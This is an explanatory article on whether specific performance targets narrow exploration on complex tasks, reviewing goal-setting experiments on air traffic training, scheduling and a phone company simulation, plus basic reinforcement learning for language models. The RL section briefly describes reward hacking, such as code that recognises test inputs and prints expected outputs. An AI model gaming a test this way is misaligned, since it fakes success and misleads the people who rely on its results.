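# Learning goals and performance goals in AI training: does a specific target narrow exploration on complex tasks?

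## What do goal researchers and AI trainers mean by goal, reward and exploration?

A performance goal is a level of result to reach, such as a 10 percent cut in costs this quarter. A learning goal is a set of knowledge or strategies to acquire, such as ten ways to build a relationship with a product's users. Both examples come from *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005), an article for managers by two researchers in goal setting. This branch of organisational psychology studies how targets affect what people achieve.

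The best-known result in goal research is that a specific, hard performance goal raises performance. In several experiments on tasks that were both complex and new to the participants, however, such goals gave no advantage, and in some, people with a target did worse than people told to do their best. One proposed reason is that the target draws attention to the result before the person has found a good way to produce it. AI trainers know a problem that sounds similar, in which a system that earns its score in one way may stop trying others. Whether the two problems are actually alike depends on what each field means by "goal", "reward" and "exploration".

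### Goal-setting theory

Edwin Locke set out goal-setting theory in the 1960s and later developed it with Gary Latham. Mento, Steel and Karren (1987) reduce it to two premises in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*. The first is that hard goals, if people accept them, lead to higher performance than easy goals. The second is that specific hard goals lead to higher performance than general goals, "do best" instructions or no goal.

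By 1981 Locke and others had counted the published studies and found that 96 percent supported the premise about specific goals. That count didn't measure the size of the effect, so Mento and colleagues pooled the data. Across 70 studies with 7,407 participants, people with hard goals outperformed people with easy goals by 0.58 standard deviations, after a correction for measurement error. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a hard goal does better than about 72 percent of people with an easy one. Locke and Latham's 2002 review of the field, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, reports effect sizes from 0.42 to 0.80 for specific hard goals compared with do-your-best instructions. Under the same assumption, the average person with a specific hard goal does better than 66 to 79 percent of people told to do their best.

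According to Seijts and Latham, a goal works partly by motivating people to attend to what serves it, match their effort to its difficulty and keep going until they reach it. It can also prompt them to think of better methods. When the timber company Weyerhaeuser gave its truck drivers a target number of trips a day between the logging site and the mill, the drivers began to coordinate by radio so that a truck was always at the site when logs were ready to load. The target led them to apply a skill they already had to a job they understood. Most of the evidence for goal-setting theory comes from situations like this.

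The theory therefore holds only under certain conditions. People must commit to the goal, since a target they privately reject gives them no reason to work harder. They need feedback on their progress; in one study of pulpwood crews, the sawhands carried a tally meter to count the trees they had cut. They also need the ability to do the task and circumstances that let them use it. Finally, task complexity also changes how much a goal helps. It overlaps with ability, because a complex task often requires knowledge that the person lacks.

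### Three goals for one task

*Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) shows how researchers turn these ideas into instructions. In the experiment, business students ran a simulated mobile phone company that started with 7 percent of the market. All of them read that total market share was the most important indicator of performance. The experimenters then gave each student one of three goals.

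| Goal | Core of the instruction | Number in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do-your-best goal | "do your best to achieve as much total market share as possible" | None |
| Performance goal | "achieve 21 percent or more total market share" | A level of result |
| Learning goal | "identify and implement 6 or more strategies to achieve market share" | A count of strategies |

Both goals include a number, and the experimenters described both as difficult yet attainable. Both also aim at market share, because the six strategies in the learning goal are strategies for gaining it. The goals differ in what the student has to produce. A student who reached 21 percent by luck, or with one good idea, would meet the performance goal, while a student who came up with six strategies would meet the learning goal even if those strategies barely moved the company's market share.

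The wordings differ in other ways too. Students with the learning goal read an extra sentence saying that thinking about strategies leads to higher performance, and their goal was to put strategies into practice as well as find them. The students also saw the goals differently from how the experimenters designed them. On a five-point scale of specificity, the learning goal scored 3.37, almost the same as the do-your-best goal at 3.36, while the performance goal scored 3.75. Seijts and colleagues suggest that people may reserve the word "specific" for outcomes. Still, a comparison between a learning goal and a performance goal changes more than the number in the goal.

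### Goal orientation

Researchers in a second field, which began in educational psychology, use almost the same terms to mean something else. Carol Dweck and her colleagues studied why some children persist after failure while others of similar ability give up. Elliott and Dweck (1988) say that people who pursue learning goals want to develop their ability over time, while people who pursue performance goals want to show that they have ability, and may pass up a chance to learn if a safer task will make them look competent. Dweck and Leggett (1988), in *A Social-Cognitive Approach to Motivation and Personality*, trace the difference to people's implicit theories, which orient them towards one kind of goal or the other.

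Researchers usually call this tendency goal orientation and mostly measure it with questionnaires. One item for a learning orientation reads "I prefer challenging and difficult tasks so that I'll learn a great deal." Researchers later split the performance orientation into a wish to prove one's competence and a wish to avoid looking incompetent. Some try to induce an orientation for the length of an experiment by urging people to focus on learning or on how well they are doing, but do not set them a specific, challenging target.

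Performance orientation and performance goals have similar names, but Seijts and colleagues do not treat them as interchangeable. People with a strong performance orientation prefer fairly certain success, because success brings approval. A performance goal in Locke's sense is supposed to be hard enough that failure is a real possibility. Educational psychology has a good deal of evidence that a performance orientation harms learning, but it would be a serious mistake to take this as evidence that a performance goal does too.

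In their experiment, students filled in an orientation questionnaire two weeks before they received a goal. Among those with the do-your-best goal, a learning orientation correlated with higher market share (.28), while the wishes to prove competence and to avoid looking incompetent correlated with lower market share (−.36 and −.37). None of these correlations was statistically significant among students with the 21 percent target. Seijts and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a specific goal gives people clear cues about what to do and leaves less room for personality to affect their performance. However, a learning orientation still correlated with better performance among students with the learning goal (.35). From here on, "learning goal" and "performance goal" mean assigned goals, and "orientation" means the personal tendency.

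### What makes a task complex

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) gives the standard definition of complexity in goal research. It treats every task as having products (what the person is meant to produce), acts (what the person must do) and information cues (what the person must take into account). Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity grows with the relationships between them, for instance when acts must be done in a certain order or when the right amount of one depends on another. A task has dynamic complexity if those relationships change while the person is doing it.

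The phone company simulation scores high on all three dimensions. It ran for thirteen rounds, each representing a year, and students made decisions in ten areas, from pricing and advertising to alliances with other firms. The decisions interact, because a company that wins subscribers also has to raise money to buy the radio capacity to carry their calls. After the eighth year, the simulated government deregulated the industry. Until then, a larger sales force and more advertising had helped a company grow. Afterwards, alliances and cost control worked best and heavy advertising reduced profits, so a student who simply worked harder at the early strategy would have fallen behind.

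Wood's measure describes the task but not the person doing it. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, object that the same material can be complex for a novice and simple for an expert. They measure complexity by counting the elements a person must hold in mind at once. For a beginner in algebra, solving 3x = 9 involves 15 interacting symbols, while someone who knows the procedure recalls it as a few familiar units. They also distinguish complexity from difficulty. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult because there are so many, but it is not complex, because nobody needs to know the symbol for chlorine to learn the one for sodium.

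Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, instead treat complexity as a property of the task and the situation, and difficulty as a person's experience of that complexity. They compared the performance of 294 students on four simulated systems and found that the total number of variables was a poor guide to complexity, and that the largest number of influences on any single outcome was a better one. They also caution that acceptable results don't necessarily show learning, because people can sometimes control a system by correcting each error as it appears, without knowing how the system works.

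No definition of task complexity is generally accepted; Chen and colleagues cite a review that found 24. For goal setting, the definition has to take into account what the person knows. Seijts and Latham report that engineers and scientists at Weyerhaeuser, whose jobs they call highly complex, improved markedly after helping to set specific, high performance goals. They advise managers to set such a goal only once an employee has the knowledge to attain it. The dispute is about tasks that have many interacting or changing parts and that the person does not yet know how to handle, so that effort alone achieves little.

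### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions rather than showing it the right ones. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

Take a program that must find its way out of a maze with ten junctions, each offering a left and a right turn. Only one sequence of ten turns leads to the exit. The program's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, here a probability of turning left at each junction. Before training, every probability is one half. The program walks through the maze, drawing each turn at random according to the policy, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit and 0 if it does not. After a batch of walks, the training algorithm changes the policy. In a common family of methods the change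 for each turn is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward for the walk, b is the average reward over recent walks, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ log π stands for the direction in which to adjust the policy's internal numbers so that the action becomes more probable. Turns from a better-than-average walk thus become more likely, and turns from a worse-than-average walk less so.

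The reward in this maze is sparse, meaning that it is zero except when the program reaches the exit. A random walk finds the exit once in 1,024 attempts on average, and there is a 38 percent chance that a thousand attempts will all fail. As long as every attempt fails, R and b are both zero, so the formula gives zero and the policy does not change.

In a second version of the maze, a left turn at the first junction leads straight to a side door worth 0.1, while the route to the main exit begins with a right turn. Half of the early walks end at the side door and score above average, so training makes the left turn more likely. This is reasonable on the evidence so far, because a walk that turns right and then wanders at random earns about 0.002 on average. But if the policy comes to turn left 99 times in 100, it will find the larger reward at the main exit only once in 51,200 attempts, fifty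 times less often than before training.

Turning left here is exploitation, which means using what has worked so far. Turning right is exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. The program gives up a nearly certain 0.1 each time it explores, so exploring is worthwhile only if it eventually finds something better that the program can repeat. A reward is deceptive if, like the one at the side door, its early gains lead away from the best solution.

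Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. At a left-or-right junction, entropy is 1 bit if the program turns left half the time and 0.08 bits if it turns left 99 percent of the time. Entropy normally falls during learning, because a program that has learned the way out doesn't need to vary its route. This becomes a problem when the policy settles on one route before the program has found a better one.

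Developers train language models by the same principle. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A complete answer is like one walk through the maze. For problems in mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward, in which an automatic check gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Such a check is easy to run and consistent, but it usually covers only the end product. A model can pass through sound reasoning, a lucky guess, or reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

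A training run typically draws several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. Exploration here is largely the variety among those answers. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from the problem, just as in the maze. It also learns nothing if every answer passes, even if they all use the same method and a better one exists.

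## What did the experiments with people find?

Much of the case against setting performance goals too early goes back to three experiments in which 1,010 US Air Force trainees learned to direct air traffic at a simulated airport. Kanfer and Ackerman (1988) describe them in *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill Acquisition*. Some trainees had a target score and others only tried to do their best, but none had a learning goal. Gary Latham and his colleagues later added learning goals to the comparison, in two studies of scheduling and one with the mobile phone simulation.

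### Learning to land planes

The air traffic task ran on a text-only screen that showed four runways and 12 holding positions at three altitudes. A new request to enter came every seven seconds, and each plane had four to six minutes of fuel once the trainee let it in. Trainees used four keys to move planes down through the altitudes and land them, and they had to follow six rules. The hardest rule governed the short runways. Propeller planes could always use them, 747s never could, and DC-10s could only if the runway was not icy and the wind was below 40 knots. The weather changed about twice a minute. In each ten-minute trial, trainees earned 50 points for each landing and lost 10 for each broken rule and 100 for each crash.

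Kanfer and Ackerman expected a target to hurt beginners and help people with some practice. On their account, beginners need nearly all their attention to work out the rules, and tracking progress towards a target uses some of it. Once people are familiar with the rules, they have attention to spare, and a target can direct it to the task. The researchers expected both effects to be stronger in trainees with lower scores on the Air Force's aptitude tests.

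In the first experiment, 316 trainees did one trial with instructions to do their best. For the next three trials, 149 of them had a target of 1,900 points per trial and the other 167 had none. Everyone then did six more trials without a target. The target was hard to reach, and only about one trainee in ten had reached it at that stage in pilot tests. It required at least 38 landings in ten minutes, while the average trainee landed nine planes on the first trial.

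Over trials two to ten, the target did not significantly change the average number of planes landed or the number of errors, and its overall effect did not depend significantly on ability. Kanfer and Ackerman then analysed the last three trials separately and found that high-ability trainees who had earlier had the target were pulling slightly ahead by the tenth. This is weak evidence, because they ran the test only after the main comparison had found no significant effect.

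The null result is hard to interpret because the trainees may have partly given up on the target. They reported thinking about it almost all the time, but on average they expected to score only 1,604 points. They also had 27 chances to check their progress and used fewer than five. Kanfer and Ackerman suggest that trainees with little confidence of success put their attention into landing planes instead. If so, an early target might do harm only when people take it seriously.

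In the second experiment, 142 new trainees were given a target only after four trials of doing their best. The target was 2,200 points for each of the next three trials. They were more confident of reaching it than the beginners had been of reaching 1,900, and they checked their progress more often, about seven times on average. The number of landings they made rose faster over the last six trials than it did for trainees who never had a target.

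This fits the prediction, but the comparison is imperfect. The trainees without a target came from the first experiment, so Kanfer and Ackerman had not randomly assigned people from a single pool to the two groups. Even within the first experiment, they had assigned goals to whole flights, the groups of 25 to 29 recruits in which the Air Force trained them. Any difference between flights could therefore look like an effect of the goal.

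### Rules first or keystrokes first

The third experiment is the most informative because it varied what trainees knew before they received a target. All 552 trainees did 210 short exercises, which took about 40 minutes, before starting the full task. About half studied the rules. They saw a still picture of the screen and one of the six rules, and answered whether a particular move was legal. The rest practised typing the keystrokes that moved a plane through the holding levels and onto a runway, which taught them how to carry out a move but not how to choose one.

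Both kinds of practice improved trainees' early performance. Those without a target landed 12.0 planes on their first full trial, compared with 8.5 for people in the first experiment who had no such practice. But only the rules exercises improved trainees' knowledge of the rules. On a 14-point written test, trainees who had studied the rules scored 5.7, while those who had practised keystrokes scored 4.8, about the same as people who had done neither.

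Within each kind of training, Kanfer and Ackerman randomly gave half the trainees a target of 2,200 points for the first three of six full trials. Averaged over all trainees, the target again made no significant difference to landings, but this time trainees who had studied the rules landed more planes with a target than without one, and trainees who had practised keystrokes landed fewer. If the target worked equally well after either kind of training, a gap this large between the two effects would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Both effects were still visible on the sixth trial, although nobody had been given a target since the third.

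As Kanfer and Ackerman had predicted, the target's effect depended on trainees' ability. Low-ability trainees who had studied the rules gained most from the target, and by the end they landed as many planes as high-ability trainees. The target did the most harm to low-ability trainees who had practised keystrokes, whose landings levelled off well below those of every other group.

Confidence cannot easily explain these results, because the two training groups were about equally sure that they could reach the target, unlike the trainees in the first two experiments. After the last three trials, trainees who had practised keystrokes and then had a target reported less attention to the task, more stray thoughts and more dissatisfaction with themselves than the other groups.

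The target also had two drawbacks that the number of landings doesn't reflect. Trainees with a target made more errors (12.3 per trial, compared with 10.8), and this difference did not depend significantly on their training. They also scored lower on the test of the rules (5.0 out of 14, compared with 5.5). That difference is small, but the test is the only direct measure of what trainees had learned rather than how well they performed.

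Kanfer and Ackerman tested whether the target's effect differed between the two kinds of training, and it clearly did. But they did not report a separate test of whether the harm to the keystroke group alone was larger than chance would produce. On the first trial, where they expected the most harm, the target lowered landings overall, and more so in the keystroke group, but they describe the difference between the groups as not large.

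Two further experiments on the same task suggest that how trainees cope also matters. In *Ability and Metacognitive Determinants of Skill Acquisition*, Kanfer and Ackerman (1990) taught some learners to control their emotions during the task and others to control their motivation. The emotion-control training helped lower-ability learners, and the motivation-control training helped higher-ability learners.

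### How later papers describe the airport experiments

Later authors usually cite the journal article that Kanfer and Ackerman published on this work in 1989, and their summaries are simpler than the results in the 1988 account. Seijts and colleagues write that when people lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, a specific high goal lowered their performance compared with a goal of doing their best. Seijts and Latham tell managers that such a goal is harmful in the early stages of learning.

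That is a fair description of the trainees who had practised only keystrokes. It doesn't fit the first experiment, in which people with ten minutes' experience of the full task received a very hard target and on average did neither better nor worse than the others. The summaries also leave out that just forty minutes of questions about the rules reversed the effect, making a target useful on a task that trainees had never performed in full. Seijts and Latham's advice to wait until an employee has the knowledge to attain a performance goal agrees with this result. But "early in learning" is too broad a description of when a target does harm, because in these experiments that depended on what the trainee had learned so far.

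### Adding a learning goal

Kanfer and Ackerman's design could show when a target is worse than no target, but not whether a different specific goal would do better. Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. "Outcome goal" is their term for a performance goal.

On the simple task, students with a performance goal produced significantly more correct schedules than students told to do their best, as goal-setting theory predicts. On the complex task, students with a learning goal did significantly better than both other groups and used more effective strategies. They were also more confident in their ability than the students told to do their best. But according to Seijts and colleagues, Winters and Latham found that a learning goal lowers performance when people already know how to do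 the task, because they look for strategies they don't need.

Seijts and colleagues report that, on the complex task in Winters and Latham's 1996 study, students with a do-your-best goal outperformed students with a performance goal, as in Kanfer and Ackerman's work. The abstract of the 1996 article does not list this difference. The account is probably reliable because Latham co-wrote both papers, but Winters and Latham gave much more prominence to the learning goal's advantage.

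In a single study, *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, Seijts and Latham (2001) gave 96 people a class-scheduling task that required them to acquire knowledge before they could do it correctly. People with a specific, difficult performance goal did worst, people told to do their best came next, and people with a specific, difficult learning goal did best. People were also more committed to the learning goal than to the performance goal.

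The researchers also tested whether it helps to add proximal goals, which are smaller goals on the way to the main one. People with both a learning goal and proximal goals used more strategies than any other group, but they did not perform better than people with a learning goal alone. Although people who discovered more useful strategies tended to perform better across the study, this result shows that the number of strategies used is not a reliable measure of success. This matters because learning goals in this research usually ask for a number of strategies.

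### The mobile phone simulation

Seijts and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies with a learning goal, using the simulated phone company. They randomly assigned 170 final-year business students to a target of 21 percent market share (61 students), a goal of six or more strategies (50) or a do-your-best goal (59). All the students had taken a course in strategic management and read a case about the company two weeks earlier. The students expected 15 rounds of decisions, but the experimenters stopped after 13 so that nobody would gamble at the end.

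Variety paid off in this simulation. During the first eight years, a company could gain market share in five main ways:

- buy licences in every available region
- add radio capacity
- raise capital
- spend more on sales staff and advertising
- concentrate on business customers

The more of these strategies a student used, the more the company's share grew, and the same was true of the two strategies that worked best after deregulation. A student trying to find six strategies was therefore aiming for something close to what the simulation rewarded.

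Seijts and colleagues measured market share at three points.

| Goal | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 13 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning goal | 7.71% | 8.97% | 11.12% | 9.27% |
| Do-your-best goal | 6.68% | 5.99% | 7.50% | 6.72% |
| Performance goal | 6.72% | 5.60% | 6.44% | 6.25% |

Students with the learning goal did significantly better than both other groups. On average, their market share was about 0.6 standard deviations above that of students with the performance goal and about 0.5 above that of students told to do their best. Their lead grew as the simulation went on. Companies run by students with the performance goal finished, on average, slightly below their starting market share of 7 percent.

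Seijts and Latham wrote in 2005 that the learning goal produced a market share "almost twice as high" as the performance goal. That is roughly true of the final year, when the share was 73 percent higher. Over the whole run, it was 48 percent higher.

Results also varied widely between students. In the final year, the standard deviation among students with the learning goal was 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as their average share. Since a share cannot fall below zero, this suggests that a minority of very successful companies pulled the average up. Most students in every group fell far short of 21 percent. Eight of the 50 students with the learning goal reached it, compared with six of the 59 told to do their best and one of the 61 whose goal was 21 percent.

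Average market share differed by less than half a percentage point between the performance goal and the do-your-best goal, and the difference was not statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 points in favour of doing one's best to 1.0 point in favour of the target, or from about 0.5 standard deviations against the target to about 0.2 in its favour. The target may therefore have done moderate harm, or none. The interval does rule out the usual benefit of 0.42 standard deviations or more, and Seijts and colleagues remark that their result would have been astonishing in a standard goal-setting experiment.

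### Information, time and commitment

After the opening rounds, students could spend the company's money on up to two pieces of information per round, one about the industry and one about customers, at $25,000 each. On a combined measure of these purchases, students with the learning goal averaged 4.00, those with the performance goal 2.83 and those told to do their best 2.48. The purchases therefore give no sign that a performance target makes people search less. Students with that target bought slightly more information than those told to do their best, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Students with the learning goal bought the most, although their lead over the performance-goal group falls just short of statistical significance on the published figures.

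Students with the learning goal also spent longer on the simulation, an average of 102 minutes, compared with 95 for those told to do their best and 91 for those with the performance goal. Both differences are significant. Seijts and colleagues interpret the extra time as time spent acquiring knowledge. It also means that the groups did not put in equal effort, at least as measured by time. In Kanfer and Ackerman's airport experiments, trainees had exactly ten minutes per trial, so they could not improve a result by taking longer.

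Seijts and colleagues propose that the learning goal raised market share by making students more confident, which led them to seek more information. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not establish the order of events. Students with the learning goal were already ahead by year 2, before students could choose which information to buy. The experimenters first measured confidence at the end of that year, by asking students what market share they thought they could reach. By then students had seen their early results, so early success may have produced some of that confidence.

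Commitment followed a similar course, falling over the simulation from 3.77 to 3.28 on a five-point scale for the performance goal, but only from 3.92 to 3.71 for the learning goal. Seijts and colleagues think students lost commitment to the 21 percent target because they were not reaching it. This complicates the result, because goal-setting theory predicts a benefit only if people stay committed. The experiment tested a target that nearly everyone would miss, and students might have stayed more committed to a more modest one.

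It is unknown whether students with the learning goal also missed their goal, because Seijts and colleagues did not count how many strategies each student put into practice or test whether students had discovered how the simulation worked. They list this as a limitation. The two scheduling studies did count strategies. In the phone simulation, the evidence that students with the learning goal learned more is indirect and comes from their information purchases, their time and their results.

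### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People often cite these experiments as evidence that performance goals backfire on complex tasks. That idea combines two claims: that a learning goal leads to better performance than a performance goal, and that a do-your-best goal does too. The experiments do not support the two claims equally.

| Study | Did a learning goal beat a performance goal? | Did a do-your-best goal beat a performance goal? |
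|---|---|---|
| Kanfer and Ackerman, target early in practice | Not tested | No significant difference on average |
| Kanfer and Ackerman, target later in practice | Not tested | No; trainees with a target improved faster |
| Kanfer and Ackerman, after separate training | Not tested | Yes after keystroke practice; no after study of the rules |
| Winters and Latham, complex task | Yes | Yes, according to the 2004 summary |
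| Seijts and Latham, 2001 | Yes | Yes |
| Seijts and colleagues, 2004 | Yes | No significant difference |

In all three studies that tested a learning goal, people given one did better than people given a performance goal. The studies involved 380 people in total, some of whom did the simple scheduling task, and Latham was an author of all three studies. Their agreement is good evidence that the effect can occur, but the results come from a small group of collaborators, and later attempts to repeat the finding have not all succeeded.

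The evidence that people do better with no target is more mixed. The 2001 scheduling study supports it directly, and according to the later account, the 1996 study does too. Kanfer and Ackerman's work supports it only for trainees who had practised the keystrokes but not studied the rules. In the phone simulation, the largest study to compare all three goals, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

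The comparison with do-your-best goals is more relevant to whether targets narrow exploration. People with a learning goal could outperform people with a performance goal just because they are told to look for strategies, even if the performance goal does no harm. The phone simulation is consistent with that explanation, since students with a target did about as well as students without one and bought about as much information. The results for the keystroke-trained air traffic trainees are harder to explain this way, because nobody told either group to look for strategies and the trainees with a target still landed fewer planes.

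## How well does the human finding hold up?

Researchers outside Latham's group have compared learning goals with performance goals on other complex tasks. In one experiment the type of goal made no significant difference, and in another a specific learning goal led to the worst results. The original experiments also have design problems that could explain part of the learning goal's advantage.

### A shirt factory

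In *Can motto-goals outperform learning and performance goals?* (2016), Rohe, Funke and colleagues tried to repeat the finding on a task they considered more complex than the earlier ones. Their 123 participants, most of them psychology students, managed the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory with 24 linked variables. They could set 12 directly, such as salaries, and influence the other 12, such as job satisfaction, only indirectly. Everyone explored the system freely for six simulated months and then ran the factory for twelve more, with instructions to maximise the company's value.

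The performance goal was a company value of at least 250,000, and the learning goal was to learn at least 15 relationships between the variables. In earlier studies, only the best tenth of participants had reached these levels. The experimenters set the levels, but participants put their goal into their own words and added when, how and why they meant to reach it. A third group wrote a "motto-goal", a personal image of how to approach the task, such as climbing a mountain step by step.

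The type of goal had no significant effect on performance. Factories lost value in all three groups, on average about 74,000 with a learning goal, 90,000 with a performance goal and 95,000 with a motto-goal. The learning goal group did better than the performance goal group by about 0.24 standard deviations. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 in favour of the performance goal to 0.67 in favour of the learning goal, so the result is compatible with no effect, but also with the 0.6 that Seijts and colleagues found in the phone simulation.

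Rohe and colleagues based their sample size on the 2004 result. If the true advantage is smaller, say 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with about 40 people per goal would detect it only about four times in ten. The six months of free exploration may also have reduced any difference, because it gave people with a performance goal a chance to learn too.

Rohe and colleagues suggest instead that the Tailorshop was so complex that people's ability mattered more than their goal. The average factory gained value in only about two months of the year, which fits that explanation. But learning goals are meant to help most on complex tasks. If they stop helping on very complex ones, the theory needs an upper limit on task complexity as well as a lower one.

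### Teams with a list of things to learn

A clearer challenge comes from Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues (2013), in *Goal setting in teams*. They had 320 students, in 80 teams of four, guard a restricted area in a military simulation. Each member was responsible for one quarter of the area, but could pass on information about approaching forces and help in the other quarters. After about 90 minutes of training, each team received one of three goals:

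- a specific learning goal, which listed six things to learn, such as how to tell enemy forces apart and how to trade speed against accuracy
- a general learning goal, which was to do their best to learn the task
- a performance goal of 1,230 points for attack and 41,000 for defence, a level that the best 20 to 25 percent of earlier teams had reached

Teams with the specific learning goal did worse than teams with either other goal. The type of goal accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in performance. The differences were larger in a harder version of the task, which had more forces to track, an uneven workload and enemy behavior that the training had not covered. In that version, teams with the specific learning goal also shared less information and their members helped each other less, and teams that coordinated less tended to score lower.

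Nahrgang and colleagues propose that the list narrowed every member's attention to the same six topics, although they did not measure attention. If they are right, a learning goal can narrow people's focus too. Experiments with individuals, however, suggest that specific learning goals can help. In Seijts and Latham's 2001 scheduling study, people with a specific learning goal outperformed people told to do their best.

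Goal-setting theory can explain part of the team result. The students had ninety minutes of training, more than twice as long as the practice with the rules that made a target useful to Kanfer and Ackerman's trainees. They may already have known enough to benefit from a performance goal, and the learning goal may have led them to go back over material from the training. This explanation fits the harder version less well, because those teams had something new to learn and the specific learning goal did the most harm there.

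Teamwork is the other obvious difference from the earlier experiments. Nahrgang and colleagues did not test individuals on the same task, so we can't tell from their experiment whether working in a team reversed the effect. The experiment is good evidence against applying the advice about learning goals to teams, but weaker evidence about people working alone.

### Separating learning from specificity

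When people with a learning goal do better, something other than the aim of learning may explain it. The goals in these experiments also differ in how specific and how hard they are, and in how much they reveal about the task.

In a master's thesis, *Learning and Performance Goals*, Schmidt (2008) tried to separate the effect of a goal's content from the effect of its specificity. The 254 participants learned a radar simulation in which they identified targets and decided whether to shoot them. About half had a learning goal that listed skills to master, and some of these lists included numbers, such as ten checks of a target's speed. The others had a performance goal, either to score 970 points or to do their best to reach a high score.

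The attempt to separate a goal's content from its specificity failed. People given goals with numbers did not rate their goals as significantly more specific than people given goals without numbers did. People given the learning goal without numbers also rated their goal as more specific than people told to aim for a high score rated theirs. A list of skills may seem specific even without numbers. Schmidt looked for a technical fault, found none, and concluded that content and specificity were still confounded.

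In the thesis, people with performance goals made fewer of the moves that Schmidt counted as exploring the task. However, the count included actions that people with learning goals had been told to master, such as selecting special marker targets, so the result may show only that people pursued the goals they were given.

In 1989, Edwin Locke and three colleagues varied the difficulty and specificity of goals separately. Harder goals raised performance. More specific goals did not raise it on average, but they made people's results more alike. Schmidt reports that Locke and Latham have since maintained that specificity has no effect of its own. If so, it could not explain the learning goal's advantage. Schmidt objects that the tasks were simple, such as reacting to a light, and that none of the goals was a learning goal. The 1989 experiments therefore don't settle whether specificity affects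 performance on complex tasks.

Other research suggests that a learning goal does not need a number to be useful. Steve Kozlowski and Bradford Bell, who worked separately from Latham's group, compared performance goals that specified a score with learning goals that told people to master parts of the task. According to Schmidt's summary, learning goals generally improved results on complex tasks, including performance when the task changed. This is independent support for learning goals, but the two kinds of goal still differed in both specificity and content, so the research does not separate the effects of each.

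### Hints and difficulty

A learning goal can also give away part of the answer. In the phone simulation, the instruction to use six or more strategies was a hint that students with the 21 percent target did not get.

The scheduling experiments may have had the same problem. Schmidt reports that Winters and Latham based the learning goal on the number of strategies that very successful people had used in a pilot study, and that Seijts and Latham used the same figures in 2001. The goal therefore told people roughly how many strategies a good performer needs. A fairer test would also give this information to people with a performance goal, for instance by telling them that successful performers use at least six strategies.

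Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether hints produced much of the earlier effect. In the Tailorshop experiment, people with a learning goal were told to understand relationships, but not which actions would work. Their advantage was small and not significant, as we would expect if hints mattered. But Nahrgang and colleagues gave their teams a list of skills that the researchers considered critical to success, and those teams did worst, so a hint is evidently not enough to make a learning goal work.

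The target's difficulty is another possible explanation, because almost nobody given the 21 percent target reached it. Researchers normally choose a level that 10 to 15 percent of people reach, and about 10 percent of the students told to do their best reached 21 percent, so the target was not unusually hard for a study of this kind. Even so, students who kept missing it may have become discouraged, and the learning goal may have been easier to meet.

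Schmidt's data are consistent with this. Among people with performance goals, those with the 970-point target felt further from their goal than those simply aiming for a high score. Adding numbers to learning goals made no significant difference to how far away the goal seemed. People who felt further from their goal were less confident and more frustrated, and their thoughts wandered more. But poor results could have caused all of these feelings, so the correlations do not show that the target did harm.

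The Tailorshop experiment came closest to making the two goals equally hard. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the difficulty of reaching the learning goal at 7.9 and the performance goal at 8.0. The learning goal had no significant advantage, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. The team experiment had the least demanding target in these studies, and it was the only performance goal that beat a learning goal. Difficulty is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

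### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so flaws in any one of them matter less. The most relevant one is in *Learning goals*, by Seijts, Latham and Woodwark (2013). Rohe and colleagues report its result as an average advantage of 0.39 standard deviations for learning goals over performance goals on complex tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a learning goal does better than about 65 percent of people with a performance goal. The effect is moderate and smaller than the one in the phone simulation. Two of the three researchers had also run some of the original experiments, and pooling cannot remove a flaw that the experiments share.

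Two larger meta-analyses studied a different kind of performance goal. *Performance Effects of Motivational State* (Utman, 1997) pooled experiments that led some people to pursue mastery and others to try to show high ability. *A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) combined 90 studies with 11,247 participants. Its performance goals were mostly about outdoing others or appearing competent, as in Dweck's tradition, rather than reaching a fixed level such as 21 percent, and it left out studies that focused mainly on goal setting.

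| Meta-analysis | Goals compared | Advantage of learning or mastery, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Seijts, Latham and Woodwark | Assigned learning goals and performance goals | 0.39 on complex tasks |
| Utman | Pursuing mastery and showing ability | 0.53 overall; 1.18 on complex tasks; −0.03 on simple tasks |
| Noordzij and colleagues | Pursuing mastery and outdoing others or appearing competent | 0.28 overall; 0.62 when experimenters assigned the goal directly |

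Utman's figures, which Schmidt reports, support the idea that task complexity matters. According to *Performance Effects of Motivational State*, the advantage was also larger when people were tested alone. That fits the poor results of learning goals in teams, although Utman's studies did not involve assigned learning goals.

Noordzij and colleagues found that people with mastery goals outperformed people with no such goal by 0.21 standard deviations. People trying to outdo others or appear competent did 0.08 standard deviations worse than people with no such goal, but this difference was not statistically significant. Mastery goals therefore seem to have helped more than the other goals hurt. However, results varied greatly between studies, and the advantage of mastery goals was statistically significant in laboratory studies but not in schools, sport or workplaces, where there were far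 fewer studies.

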